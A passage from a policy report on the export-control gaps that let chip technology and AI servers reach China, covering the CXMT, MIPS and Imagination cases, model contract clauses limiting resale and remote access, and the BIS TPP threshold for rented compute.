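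Qimonda's patents earned about €100 million in licence fees during its insolvency and then went to its former parent, Infineon, according to TechPowerUp. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that in June 2015 Infineon sold about 7,000 patents and applications to Polaris Innovations, a subsidiary of a Canadian patent-licensing company, for about €30 million, or roughly €4,300 each. It also reports that CXMT, a memory maker founded in Hefei, China, in 2016, licensed a large set of DRAM patents from Polaris in December 2019.

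CXMT was already using Qimonda technology in production when it licensed the patents, as Shilov (2019) reported in *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP*. The licence therefore mainly gave CXMT permission to use the technology. Some of the knowledge came from about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, which CXMT's leaders have said they obtained. CXMT also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda and had led the development work on which CXMT's memory cells are based. He could tell its engineers which of Qimonda's choices to keep and how to turn a laboratory design into a product.

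The patent sales and the licence appear to have been lawful, and so was hiring a former employee of a dead company. The documents are harder to judge, because European export rules can apply to technical files as well as goods, and public accounts do not establish who supplied the files or whether the transfer needed permission. In cases involving CXMT's other recruitment, Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to the company.

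CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Its shares were worth about $523 billion at the end of their first week of trading in July 2026, according to *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Qimonda's bankruptcy in Munich accounts for only part of this success. It gave CXMT a starting point that its three larger competitors would probably not have sold it, but Wang and colleagues give more weight to the engineers CXMT has hired since and to Hefei's willingness to fund it through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT has made little high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Wang and colleagues estimate that it devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to this memory at the end of 2025.

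### Wave Computing and the Chinese rights to MIPS

MIPS is a Silicon Valley processor design from the 1980s. By 2017 it belonged to Imagination Technologies, a British chip designer that the investment firm Canyon Bridge wanted to buy. Canyon Bridge had Chinese state funding, and a purchase that included MIPS would have needed a CFIUS review. Imagination therefore sold MIPS separately to Tallwood, a Californian venture firm. Tallwood then sold it to Wave Computing, an AI chip maker in which it was a major shareholder.

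The technology reached China within two years anyway. eeNews Europe's *MIPS moves to China via Samoa* describes how a Cayman Islands subsidiary of Wave licensed MIPS to Prestige Century Investments, a company registered in Samoa, which then reassigned the licence to its Shanghai subsidiary, CIP United. A Reuters investigation, carried in The Business Standard's *Tech war chronicles*, reported a price of $60 million. Wave Computing (2019) announced in April of that year that CIP United had become the exclusive supplier of MIPS designs in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau and could develop new processor cores from them.

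Wave filed for bankruptcy in late April 2020, after it had to return $40 million to an investor. It had sold the Chinese rights earlier, and public accounts don't establish whether it already needed the money then. It plausibly did, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

The licence remained in force after the bankruptcy filing, at least at first. US bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep using intellectual property if the bankrupt owner tries to drop the contract. Congress wrote that rule to protect ordinary customers, and it protects a Chinese licensee in the same way.

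Wave's new managers said they were confident the deal had complied with export and foreign investment rules. The Reuters investigation found that such licences are legal if they comply with export controls and aren't designed to evade the rules. No authority has publicly found that Wave's licence failed to meet either condition, although the route through Samoa is a reason to ask whether it did. James Lewis, a policy expert who helped draft part of the 2018 law, said he was not surprised that Chinese companies had looked for another way to gain access after Congress restricted direct investment.

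MIPS itself found a US buyer, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The law firm Sidley (2025) represented MIPS in the merger agreement. A change of owner does not by itself cancel rights that an earlier owner sold, so a buyer like GlobalFoundries has to find out which licences are still in force.

### Imagination after Apple

Imagination designed the graphics processors in Apple's phones. In 2017 Apple said it would stop using them, and Imagination put itself up for sale. It was still solvent but had lost its largest source of income. The investment firm Canyon Bridge made an offer that September (Meyer, 2017, *Spurned Apple Supplier Imagination Finds a China-Backed Buyer*), days after the US president had blocked it from buying the American chipmaker Lattice. The British government let the Imagination purchase go ahead. Datenna, a company that researches Chinese ownership, traces 99% of the money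 in the Canyon Bridge fund to a Hong Kong company and, through it, to the state-owned investor China Reform.

Ron Black, who became Imagination's chief executive after the purchase, told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that China Reform had invited him to a teahouse in Beijing and asked him to work for it directly. He said his job would have been to move the technology "from the brains of the British engineers to the Chinese engineers" and then lay off the British engineers, according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence · 19 May 2026 · HC 124* (2026). He refused and lost his job in 2020.

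An employment tribunal has supported part of Ron Black's account. It held that his whistleblowing was the main reason for his dismissal and referred to pressure from China Reform (Employment Tribunals, *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others Reasons*, 2026). But it was deciding an employment claim, so its findings don't establish that anyone exported technology illegally.

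Imagination also licensed advanced graphics designs to two Chinese start-ups, Moore Threads and Biren. Former insiders claimed that the accompanying training was so thorough that customers might learn to reproduce Imagination's expertise, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Is Imagination Technologies China’s backdoor to AI tech?*. Imagination denied this, arguing that teaching customers to design their own processors would make no strategic sense, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*. It has said that it ended its licences with the blacklisted companies, according to Firstpost's *Chinese AI chip cos blacklisted for developing weapons*.

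The 2017 purchase was lawful, and no authority has publicly found the licences or the training unlawful. Britain's current screening law took effect in January 2022 and can't be applied to the 2017 purchase. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer who gave evidence alongside Black, told the committee that Britain has no equivalent of the American deemed-export rules, so a company can share some sensitive technology without triggering a government review.

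Canyon Bridge still owns Imagination, which continues to sell graphics designs in China and may be for sale again, according to Harold's *A new CEO, a cleared deck*.

### Contract terms that follow the technology

Because the law leaves these gaps, companies that license out chip technology have to rely partly on their contracts. The most common protection is a ban on assignment, which stops a licensee from transferring its contract to someone else. Stewart recommends extending such bans through the supply chains of US government contractors.

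An assignment clause alone is easy to get around, because a buyer can acquire the licensee's shares without transferring the contract. In the classic example, *Institut Pasteur v. Cambridge Biotech* (1997), a bankrupt biotechnology company held patent licences from the Institut Pasteur, and under its rescue plan its shares would go to one of the institute's competitors. A US appeals court let the company keep the licences because it was still the same company, and noted that the institute could have negotiated a limit on changes of ownership.

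A chip licence should therefore cover both routes. A short version might read:

> The licensee may not transfer this licence, or undergo a change of control, without the licensor's written consent. The licence ends if the licensee or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or is added to the Entity List. The licensee must then stop using the technology, delete every copy and certify the deletion.

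The second sentence depends on who owns the licensee rather than whether it can pay its debts, because bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce terms that end a contract merely because one party is insolvent. The third sentence is the weakest, since the licensor can't easily check for hidden copies and no clause can make engineers forget what they know.

This clause would not have stopped the MIPS deal either, because Wave was the licensor and wanted to sell. An earlier owner would have had to impose the restriction. When Imagination sold MIPS in 2017, it could have made Tallwood promise to grant no exclusive rights to a company from a restricted market and to obtain the same promise from the next owner. Imagination's own buyer was Chinese-backed and would have had little interest in enforcing that promise, so the US government would have needed a right to enforce it too.

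A customer that depends on a small chip designer may ask it to place source code in escrow with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if the designer fails. If the customer is in a restricted market, that release may be an export that needs a licence. The escrow agreement should therefore make release conditional on any necessary licence and name the people who may receive the files. If the whole company is being sold, the parties can also leave the most sensitive files with the agent until CFIUS and BIS have decided.

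The data room, where bidders examine the company's documents, needs the tightest control. Before granting access, the seller should find out each bidder's ultimate owners and each reader's citizenship and location. Early bidders can work from financial records and summaries. Only a small group from the leading bidder needs to see design files, and only after any required licence has been granted. A log of who opened which file will help if the seller later suspects copying. The order against Suirui is a useful guide to what to withhold. According to Freshfields, it barred Suirui from Jupiter's non-public source code, technical information, computer systems and US premises.

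Under the EAR, storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the files are end-to-end encrypted and the storage meets certain other conditions, including that the files are kept out of D:5 countries. Giving a foreign bidder the password can still require a licence.

All of these precautions depend on knowing which files contain controlled technology. Classifying thousands of design files takes engineers who understand them, and a failing company may already have laid those engineers off. A lender that expects to recover its money from the technology could require the borrower to keep an up-to-date classification list while it can still pay its staff.

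## Contract limits on resale and reexport

A company that has paid for a server owns it and can normally sell it to anyone the law allows. A manufacturer that wants a say in resale must therefore get the buyer to agree to limits in the original sale. Many sellers ask only for a promise to obey export law, which adds little because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already bind the buyer. A clause that actually limits resale requires the buyer to ask permission before selling, name the next owner and report the server's location.

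US exporters of most controlled goods must print a destination control statement on the invoice, warning that the goods may not go to another country or user without US authorisation. The statement does not oblige the buyer to tell the seller anything, so the contract has to include that obligation.

### A model clause, piece by piece

The illustrative wording below would suit a sale by the Texas manufacturer to the Malaysian neocloud. Lawyers would need to adapt it to the law that governs the contract.

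> This clause covers every server and GPU whose serial number is in the schedule, and any replacement part the Seller supplies.

Without serial numbers in the contract's schedule, the neocloud could sell its servers and point to similar ones in the same building. The schedule should list the GPUs separately from the servers, because an owner short of cash can remove the eight GPUs and leave the rest of the server in the rack. Labels are weak evidence of what a box contains. In Operation Gatekeeper, workers at US warehouses covered the manufacturer's logo with a made-up brand, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Software can also read serial numbers from Nvidia's data-centre chips, and these are harder to fake than a sticker.

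> Unless a US licence allows it, the Buyer will not sell, lease, lend or ship the Goods to anyone who is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, has its headquarters or ultimate parent there, or is on the Entity List. A change in the Buyer's ultimate parent counts as a transfer.

A clause that bans only certain destinations would not stop a sale to a Hangzhou company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. The last sentence of the clause covers a Beijing investor who rescues a neocloud by buying its shares, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not clearly treat a share purchase as a transfer of the servers. A desperate owner could still sell to a local company that has no visible Chinese parent but is buying for a hidden customer.

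> Any transfer needs the Seller's written consent. The Seller will answer within ten business days of learning the recipient's name, owners and site, and may refuse only on export-control grounds.

The consent requirement lets the manufacturer check the new owner before the servers move. It doesn't replace a licence, and the neocloud would need both to sell to the company in Kuala Lumpur. The manufacturer has only ten days to answer because a delay makes a distressed owner more likely to turn to a broker who asks no questions. The clause restricts the grounds for refusal so that the manufacturer can't block used sales to protect its sales of new machines, which could break competition law. An owner can still ignore the clause and sell without consent.

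> Before the Seller consents, the recipient will sign a certificate naming the end user, its ultimate parent, the address where the Goods will run and the intended use of the Goods. The recipient will renew the certificate every year and whenever one of these facts changes.

An end-user certificate identifies who will use the goods, and an end-use certificate states what they will be used for. Sellers often combine them in one form. The certificate commits the recipient to claims that someone can check, and a false certificate helps prove intent later. But a smuggler will readily sign a false certificate. Prosecutors allege that the four men arrested in November 2025 over the Alabama route used a Florida front company, Janford Realtor, and fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand.

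Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* recommends that data centre operators require customers to recertify their use periodically. A failing company's situation can change in less than a year, so the model clause also requires a new certificate when the facts change.

> The Buyer will include these terms in its contract with the recipient, require the recipient to do the same with the next recipient, and give the Seller the right to enforce them directly.

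This flow-down term is meant to bind each later owner of the server to the same promise. The manufacturer needs the right of direct enforcement because it has no contract with the second buyer. English and Singaporean law let a third party enforce a term if the contract provides for it, but Malaysian law generally does not. The manufacturer could avoid this problem by signing a short agreement with each new owner.

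A distressed owner has a reason to omit the terms, because a broker will pay more for servers sold without them. The chain also becomes less reliable with each sale. If the third owner omits the terms and then closes down, the fourth owner has no contractual duty to follow them.

> The Buyer will give 15 business days' notice before moving the Goods from their registered site. In an emergency it may move them to a warehouse named in the schedule and give notice within two days.

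The contract covers moves within a country that the EAR leave out. If the neocloud trucks its servers from Johor Bahru to a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur and remains their user, it has probably made no in-country transfer under the EAR, but a quiet move to a warehouse is a natural first step in a secret sale. The emergency provision is for server owners who lose their space, as Megaspeed's Malaysian unit is about to. The clause does not bind a landlord who moves the servers.

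> The Buyer will record the location, users and sale price of the Goods, keep the records for five years after disposing of the Goods, and send the Seller copies each time it moves or sells the Goods.

Five years matches the EAR's record-keeping period. The copies are essential if a company fails, because it may lose its accounts system and the staff who understood it. The manufacturer can also compare the copies with the results of an inspection, which needs a separate clause.

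> If the Buyer breaches this clause, the Seller may stop deliveries, support and software updates, and may recover everything the Buyer received for the Goods.

The contract has to set damages in advance because a manufacturer that has been paid in full can prove little loss when its customer resells a server. A percentage of the original price is a poor measure because the customer can pay it and still profit, as in the broken Shenzhen contracts. Basing the sum on what the customer received from the resale avoids this problem, but US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is unreasonably large. The manufacturer would have to argue that harm to its own licences and reputation justifies the amount.

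### What sellers actually publish

Published terms are mostly looser than the model. The table compares six documents, including two cloud contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025) apply to its online marketplace. The other hardware terms come from Supermicro's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020); the *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026), a form from the Florida reseller xByte Technologies; and ASUS's *Appendix Export Control and Sanctions Compliance*, a distributor contract. The cloud contracts are CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreements* with OpenAI and Meta.

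| Terms | Resale | Places or people named | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia marketplace | Purchase must be for own use, "not for resale" | Russia, Iran and others, but not China | Buyer covers Nvidia's losses |
| Supermicro | Allowed if lawful; no consent needed | None | Damages up to the price paid |
| xByte | Allowed if lawful; no consent needed | China, Hong Kong, Macau, embargoed countries, listed parties | Seller may stop shipments |
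| ASUS | Allowed on conditions | Russia, other sanctioned countries, listed parties | Termination; for Russia, a penalty of up to 10% |
| CoreWeave–OpenAI | No renting or reselling of the service unless both agree | Countries and parties under US sanctions | Partly redacted |
| CoreWeave–Meta | No renting or transfer without written approval | Countries and parties under US sanctions | Termination |

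Nvidia's list of prohibited countries omits China, but its buyers also promise not to reexport anything without a required licence. That promise legally covers China, though less clearly than naming it would. xByte Technologies, by contrast, bars China outright, with no exception for licensed sales. It also tells the customer in plain language to keep invoices and report suspected violations, but does not ask for serial numbers or the name of the next buyer.

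Supermicro's document dates from December 2020, almost two years before the first chip controls. Its cap on damages would be a serious weakness today. Suppose an owner sells a $550,000 server for $1.5 million and then pays the manufacturer the maximum damages, which equal the original price. The owner keeps $950,000, which is $400,000 more than a lawful sale at full price would bring in. If a broker had paid only $700,000, the owner would keep $150,000 after damages, and the lawful sale would bring in more.

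ASUS has the most detailed certificate of the six. It prohibits selling, renting or leasing to listed parties and includes questions about the purchaser's ultimate owners. But the certificate excludes items classified under 3A090 and 4A090, so it does not apply to the most tightly controlled AI servers. The *Giga-byte Group Export Control Policy*, from another Taiwanese manufacturer, requires customers to answer the company's requests for information about a sale and comply with the terms of any export licence.

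In both cloud contracts, the reexport clause refers to sanctions administered by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control. Those sanctions don't cover most Chinese AI companies, so the general duty to obey the law and the ban on renting the service to others matter more. Under the Meta contract, if Meta doesn't fix a breach in time, CoreWeave may sell the servers reserved for Meta and deduct the proceeds from what Meta owes. The contract provision doesn't limit who may buy the servers, so any limit must come from the EAR.

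Large buyers may promise more than these documents show. A neocloud that orders thousands of servers usually negotiates its own contract, and few of those contracts are public.

### Article 12g, a clause required by law

Article 12g of EU Regulation 833/2014, added in December 2023, requires some exporters to prohibit reexport to Russia in their sales contracts. Exporters had to include the clause in new contracts from 20 March 2024 and in older contracts still running in 2025.

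The rule covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", according to the European Commission's *"No Re-Export to Russia" Clause* (2024). The high priority items matter to Russia's weapons production and include processors and some computer units. The rule applies to EU companies and to foreign companies that export from the EU, as Clifford Chance's *Guidance published on no re-export to Russia clauses* (2024) explains. Sales to 11 partner countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain, are exempt. Contracts with foreign public authorities are also exempt, but the exporter must report them to its government.

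In the running example, the German distributor would probably need the clause when it sells a GPU server to Malaysia. In December 2026, a reseller reportedly offered Russian buyers B300 servers that were in Malaysia. The clause would be relevant to those servers if an EU company had supplied them. It would not restrict a sale to China.

The contract must include "adequate remedies" that are strong enough to deter the buyer. The European Commission gives termination and a financial penalty as examples, and its template leaves the penalty percentage blank. Under the template, the buyer must use its best efforts to stop later resellers from sending the goods to Russia, set up a system to monitor those resellers, and answer the exporter's questions within two weeks. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority. The German advisory firm Baker Tilly reads the guidance as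 calling for both a "noticeable" penalty and a right to end the contract.

Kyocera's *No Russia No Belarus Clause* follows the template almost word for word. ASUS copied most of the template, but filled in the blank with "up to 10%" and replaced the two-week deadline with "without undue delay". A financially distressed buyer could dispute the meaning of "without undue delay" for weeks.

Evidence that the clause reduces diversion is much harder to find. The Commission expected it to deter foreign resellers by exposing them to penalties, but its guidance contains no figures on breaches, penalties paid or goods kept out of Russia. Measuring the effect would be difficult because the EU tightened other sanctions in the same period. Baker McKenzie's *Deadline to implement "No Russia" clause under the EU's 12th package* raises the problem of buyers outside the EU being reluctant to accept the clause.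 The legal duty helps with this because an exporter can say it has no choice, and a buyer who goes to another EU supplier will meet the same demand. A US chip maker that is alone in insisting on a strict resale clause may lose the order to a competitor.

### Terms for a buyer in financial trouble

None of the clauses so far changes the reason a distressed owner has to divert its servers. A second group of terms tries to find out about the distress early and to give the owner a lawful way of raising cash:

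> The Buyer will send the Seller its quarterly accounts and will report within three business days any missed payment to a lender or landlord. It may sell the Goods to a dealer on the Seller's approved list without further consent. Before selling to anyone else, it will offer the Goods to the Seller on the same terms. The Buyer may also require the Seller to buy the Goods at the price in the schedule and to pay within ten business days. None of these sales removes the need for an export licence.

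Quarterly accounts arrive too late to be much use alone, because a neocloud can lose its tenant and its loan within two weeks. A missed payment is a faster signal, and sellers already watch for missed payments to themselves. Supermicro can check a buyer's credit before each shipment, and CoreWeave can end the Meta contract without further warning after repeated non-payment. In the OpenAI contract, each side continuously guarantees that it is not insolvent. These terms protect the seller's income, but they would not detect a neocloud that has paid the manufacturer in full and stopped paying its bank.

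If the manufacturer cancels everything when the neocloud reports its first missed payment, the neocloud will hide the missed payment for as long as possible. A better first response would be to count the servers and require weekly reports of their location.

The approved list is probably the least burdensome of these terms, because a dealer the manufacturer has already screened can close a sale quickly. The list should include dealers with US headquarters, since a Malaysian owner that files the required reports can sell to them without waiting for a licence.

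Under a right of first refusal, an owner who has found a buyer for the servers must first offer them to the manufacturer on the same terms. The manufacturer therefore learns who wants to buy them and for how much. But it can decline the offer, so the owner is not assured of a price, as it would be under a buy-back.

A buy-back raises the best lawful price in the earlier formula for the decision to divert. The table shows the risk of capture below which diversion still pays for an insolvent neocloud that has no money left to pay a fine and whose best other lawful offer is $385,000 per server.

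| Buy-back price | Limit if a broker pays $700,000 | Limit if a broker pays $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| None (lawful sale at $385,000) | 45% | 74% |
| $475,000 | 32% | 68% |
| $550,000 | 21% | 63% |
| $665,000 | 5% | 56% |

A buy-back at the original price of $550,000 halves the limit when the broker's offer is low. It has little effect when the broker offers $1.5 million, and no manufacturer would pay enough to compete with that offer.

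The speed of a lawful sale may matter more than its price, because a sale that closes after the loan payment is due is worth almost nothing to the owners. A $475,000 buy-back that closes in time lowers the limit from nearly 100% to 32%.

Debt reduces the benefit of a buy-back to the owners. If the neocloud owes $500,000 on each server, a buy-back at $475,000 goes entirely to the lender and leaves the owners no better off. At $550,000 they keep $50,000, compared with $200,000 if they divert the server to the broker for $700,000 without being caught. They would still expect to gain more by diverting unless the risk of being caught was above 75%. A buy-back therefore works best if the price is well above the loan balance, and the lender would have to agree to release the servers.

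Buying servers back at a price that covers the owner's debt is expensive for the manufacturer as the servers age. In the earlier loan example, with about 180 servers, the neocloud owes $180,000 per server after three years, when each might be worth $157,000. Clearing the debt would cost the manufacturer about $4.2 million more than the servers' market value. The larger danger is that many customers would use the buy-back right at once, in the same slump that had made the servers hard to sell. A manufacturer could limit its exposure by capping the number of servers it must take each quarter, or by offering the buy-back only to owners in countries with a high risk of diversion.

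### Who is bound by a resale limit

A contract binds only the companies that agreed to it. If the neocloud sells to a broker who signs nothing, the manufacturer can sue the neocloud for breach but generally has no contract claim against the broker. In many common-law countries, the manufacturer could sue a broker who knew about the limit and persuaded the neocloud to break it, but it would have to prove what the broker knew. A claim against the buyer in Shenzhen would be harder still. All of them remain subject to the EAR, which only the US government can enforce.

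Under a 2017 US Supreme Court ruling, a chip maker can't use its patents to limit the resale of chips it has sold, even though a patent binds people who never signed a contract with it. In that case, Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and not resell them. Impression Products bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. It had made no promise to Lexmark, so Lexmark sued it for patent infringement.

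In *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark, holding that a patent owner who sells a product gives up its patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions it tries to attach. The rule covers sales both in the United States and abroad. It protects later buyers even if they knew about a restriction and wilfully ignored it, according to Hunton's *Supreme Court Bolsters Patent Exhaustion*. Lexmark could still have sued its own customers for breach of contract, although this is difficult in practice, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017).

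The ruling was about sales, and the law professor Jason Rantanen noted that it left open how far patents can restrict goods or services that a company only licenses. A manufacturer could therefore lease its servers and remain their owner. It would then have a claim to the machines themselves as well as to damages, but it would also have to finance them.

Under Supermicro's terms, the buyer also grants the company a security interest in the hardware. This interest can still bind a later owner if Supermicro has registered it properly, but it secures only the purchase price, so it ends when the buyer has paid.

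A manufacturer that wins its claim against an insolvent neocloud may still recover little. If a court awards the manufacturer $1.5 million for a diverted server and the neocloud pays its unsecured creditors five cents on the dollar, the manufacturer receives $75,000, which is probably less than its legal costs.

### What the seller can still use

The limit can still have an effect before and after a sale. An honest buyer in Kuala Lumpur who sees a consent requirement in the ownership papers will ask whether the manufacturer agreed. If the neocloud can't answer, that is a red flag, and the buyer may walk away. The requirement therefore makes an unlawful sale harder to pass off as an ordinary one, though it has no effect on a buyer who already knows the sale is unlawful.

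A signed clause and an end-use certificate help prosecutors prove wilfulness because they are evidence that the owner knew about the restriction. A missed relocation notice or an overdue certificate can also alert the manufacturer while the servers are still in the country.

The manufacturer can also withhold repairs and support that the next owner needs. The *Terms and Conditions of Sale and Limited Warranty* of ABMX, a small US server maker, let the company hold repairs, replacements and new orders while it reviews export compliance. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) provide support for Nvidia's own servers to the customer who bought from the company or an authorised reseller, so someone who gets a server from another source can't count on support. Data-centre GPUs fail at a rate of about 9% a year, so an eight-GPU server has a 53% chance of losing at least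 one within a year (1 − 0.91⁸, if failures are independent). Repair shops in Shenzhen already fix banned Nvidia chips, which makes the loss of manufacturer support less of a deterrent.

Nvidia keeps control of its software for longer than its hardware because it licenses the software rather than selling it. The software licence (Nvidia, 2026) forbids customers to transfer the software without permission. Nvidia can suspend the software when a payment is overdue and can end the agreement if its use breaks the law. Customers must keep records for three years after the agreement ends, and the software may collect configuration and usage data to check compliance.

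That licence covers paid products such as Nvidia's AI Enterprise package. The basic drivers and programming tools are free to download, and a capable engineering team can train a model with these tools and open-source software. Losing the licence would hurt a neocloud that sells a polished service to business customers far more than it would hurt a Chinese laboratory with its own engineers.

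## Contract limits on remote access

Resale limits do not stop an owner from keeping its servers and renting out their computing power. For a financially weak owner, renting is the easiest way to earn money from a Chinese customer. The owner needs no freight forwarder, false shipping papers or buyer with millions of dollars in cash. The rent arrives every month, and a lender who visits the data centre will find no servers missing. If the authorities object, the owner can end the rental and keep the hardware.

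Until November 2026 this business was also mostly lawful, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS took a similar view of software, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A foreign customer could run a program on a US server without this counting as an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

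The main exception concerned the customer's purpose. In May 2025 BIS warned in a policy statement that a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will train AI models for a company from a D:5 country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* refers data-centre operators to this statement. The warning still applies to rentals too small for the new rule to cover.

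### How section 744.24 works

Section 744.24 controls the hardware and does not make renting access to it an export. Anyone who exports or reexports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a large amount of computing to companies from restricted markets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

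The requirement depends on what the supplier knows when the transaction takes place. If the Malaysian neocloud tells the German distributor that most of its new capacity is for a company in Hangzhou, the distributor knows enough for the requirement to apply. If a neocloud has just received a large advance from Hong Kong and won't name its customer, that is a red flag. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

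The BIS interim final rule covers direct and indirect access by any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. It applies to computing supplied "to or for" such a company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Singapore firm that rents servers to train a model for a client in Hangzhou would therefore seem to count as a restricted customer.

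A licence is necessary when the access exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures the chips' capacity rather than their use, so a tenant with access to 1,500 H100s for half of each month would probably exceed the threshold, even though its average over the month is below it. BIS is less clear about whether two restricted tenants count together. Its explanation of the rule refers to "an entity" in some places and "companies" in others, so a cautious owner will add the tenants' TPP together.

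Splitting the servers between buildings may not keep them below the threshold, because it also applies to the combined total across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each have about 7.9 million TPP apiece and 15.8 million combined.

Sites with unconnected owners don't seem to count together. A Chinese company could in principle rent 750 H100s from each of ten neoclouds. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because training needs fast connections between the chips, but it could use them to run existing models for its customers. If it connected the sites itself, the owners' data centres might then count as linked.

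The control continues after delivery. If the neocloud bought its servers for the software company in Jakarta and later gives a Hangzhou company access above the threshold, that change of use needs a licence. Whoever makes the change must get the licence, whether they are the owner, the operator or someone else, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A distressed owner usually has its servers already, so this provision is more likely to affect it than the limits on new shipments.

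The EAR normally exempt foreign-made products in which controlled US content makes up no more than 25% of the value, or 10% for a few heavily restricted countries. Section 744.24 has no such minimum, so a company can't avoid it by building US-origin chips into a foreign-made machine.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. The exemption could matter a great deal to Bridge and DayOne, because their main Chinese tenant, ByteDance, owns TikTok. But the same servers can train a language model, so a tenant could start with exempt work and later switch, and the owner would need a way to detect the change.

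Data centres that already supplied restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". A pending application is not enough, and BIS will decide each case individually, so an owner that applies in late January may have to cut off its tenant while it waits. The 90 days don't cover a new tenant who arrives in December.

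### How many chips reach the threshold

The number of chips that a restricted customer can use without triggering the licence requirement is:

**chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip, rounded down**

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the result is 757. The B300 is faster and can also multiply 4-bit numbers. Each B300 in an eight-GPU server has a peak rate of about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros. Its TPP is about 13,500 × 4, or 54,000.

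| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that exceed the threshold | Most eight-GPU servers below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 94 |
| B300 | About 54,000 | 223 | 27 |

At 8 bits, the B300 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. An owner that used this figure would think it could rent out 333 chips without exceeding the threshold. But the highest TPP across bit lengths counts, so those chips actually total about 18 million, 50% over the threshold.

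Twenty-seven B300 servers cost roughly $15 million, so even a small neocloud can exceed the threshold with one customer. A tenant below the threshold can still train a large language model. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 757 H100s would take about 12 days to match the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, though leading models now need far more.

### What Nvidia and its sellers demand

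Nvidia set its own limit on Chinese tenants shortly before BIS acted. Its cloud customers must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report covered in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Five people familiar with the matter said the limit applied only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly communicated it orally, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

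Accounts differ on what Nvidia measures. The Financial Times version refers to services, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls the limit a revenue threshold. A later report by Stan describes it as half of a customer's GPUs. These measures produce different results if Chinese tenants pay more per chip than others.

Nvidia's limit is a percentage of the owner's chips, while the legal threshold is fixed, so Nvidia's limit is stricter for small owners and looser for large ones. An owner of 300 B300s could rent 222 of them to Chinese companies without a licence under section 744.24, but only 147 under Nvidia's limit. An owner of 3,000 could rent out 1,470 under Nvidia's limit, more than six times as many as the law allows without a licence.

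Some sellers of Nvidia chips then refused to supply neoclouds that had any Chinese tenants, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by CNBC. A total ban is easy to state and requires no calculation of TPP. But it rules out small rentals that the government permits, which gives an owner who needs the income more reason to hide the tenant.

Nvidia has also begun asking neoclouds to provide lists of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to a report by The Information and adds that Nvidia has not published the requirements.

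An unwritten limit would be hard to enforce in court, especially if the signed contract says, as many do, that it is the whole agreement. The supplier's main sanction is withholding the next shipment, which is a serious threat to a neocloud that wants to expand but a much weaker one if the neocloud can't afford more chips.

### Putting the limits in writing

Regulators have already used contract-like promises about remote access. The January 2026 licensing policy for China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the ultimate consignee to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. According to a summary on JD Supra, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required some recipients to certify that they would not transfer chips, or rent out access to them, outside approved countries. For shipments above 253 million TPP, BIS would have received the certificate in advance.

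The Texas manufacturer could add the following terms to its sale to the Malaysian neocloud. The wording is illustrative.

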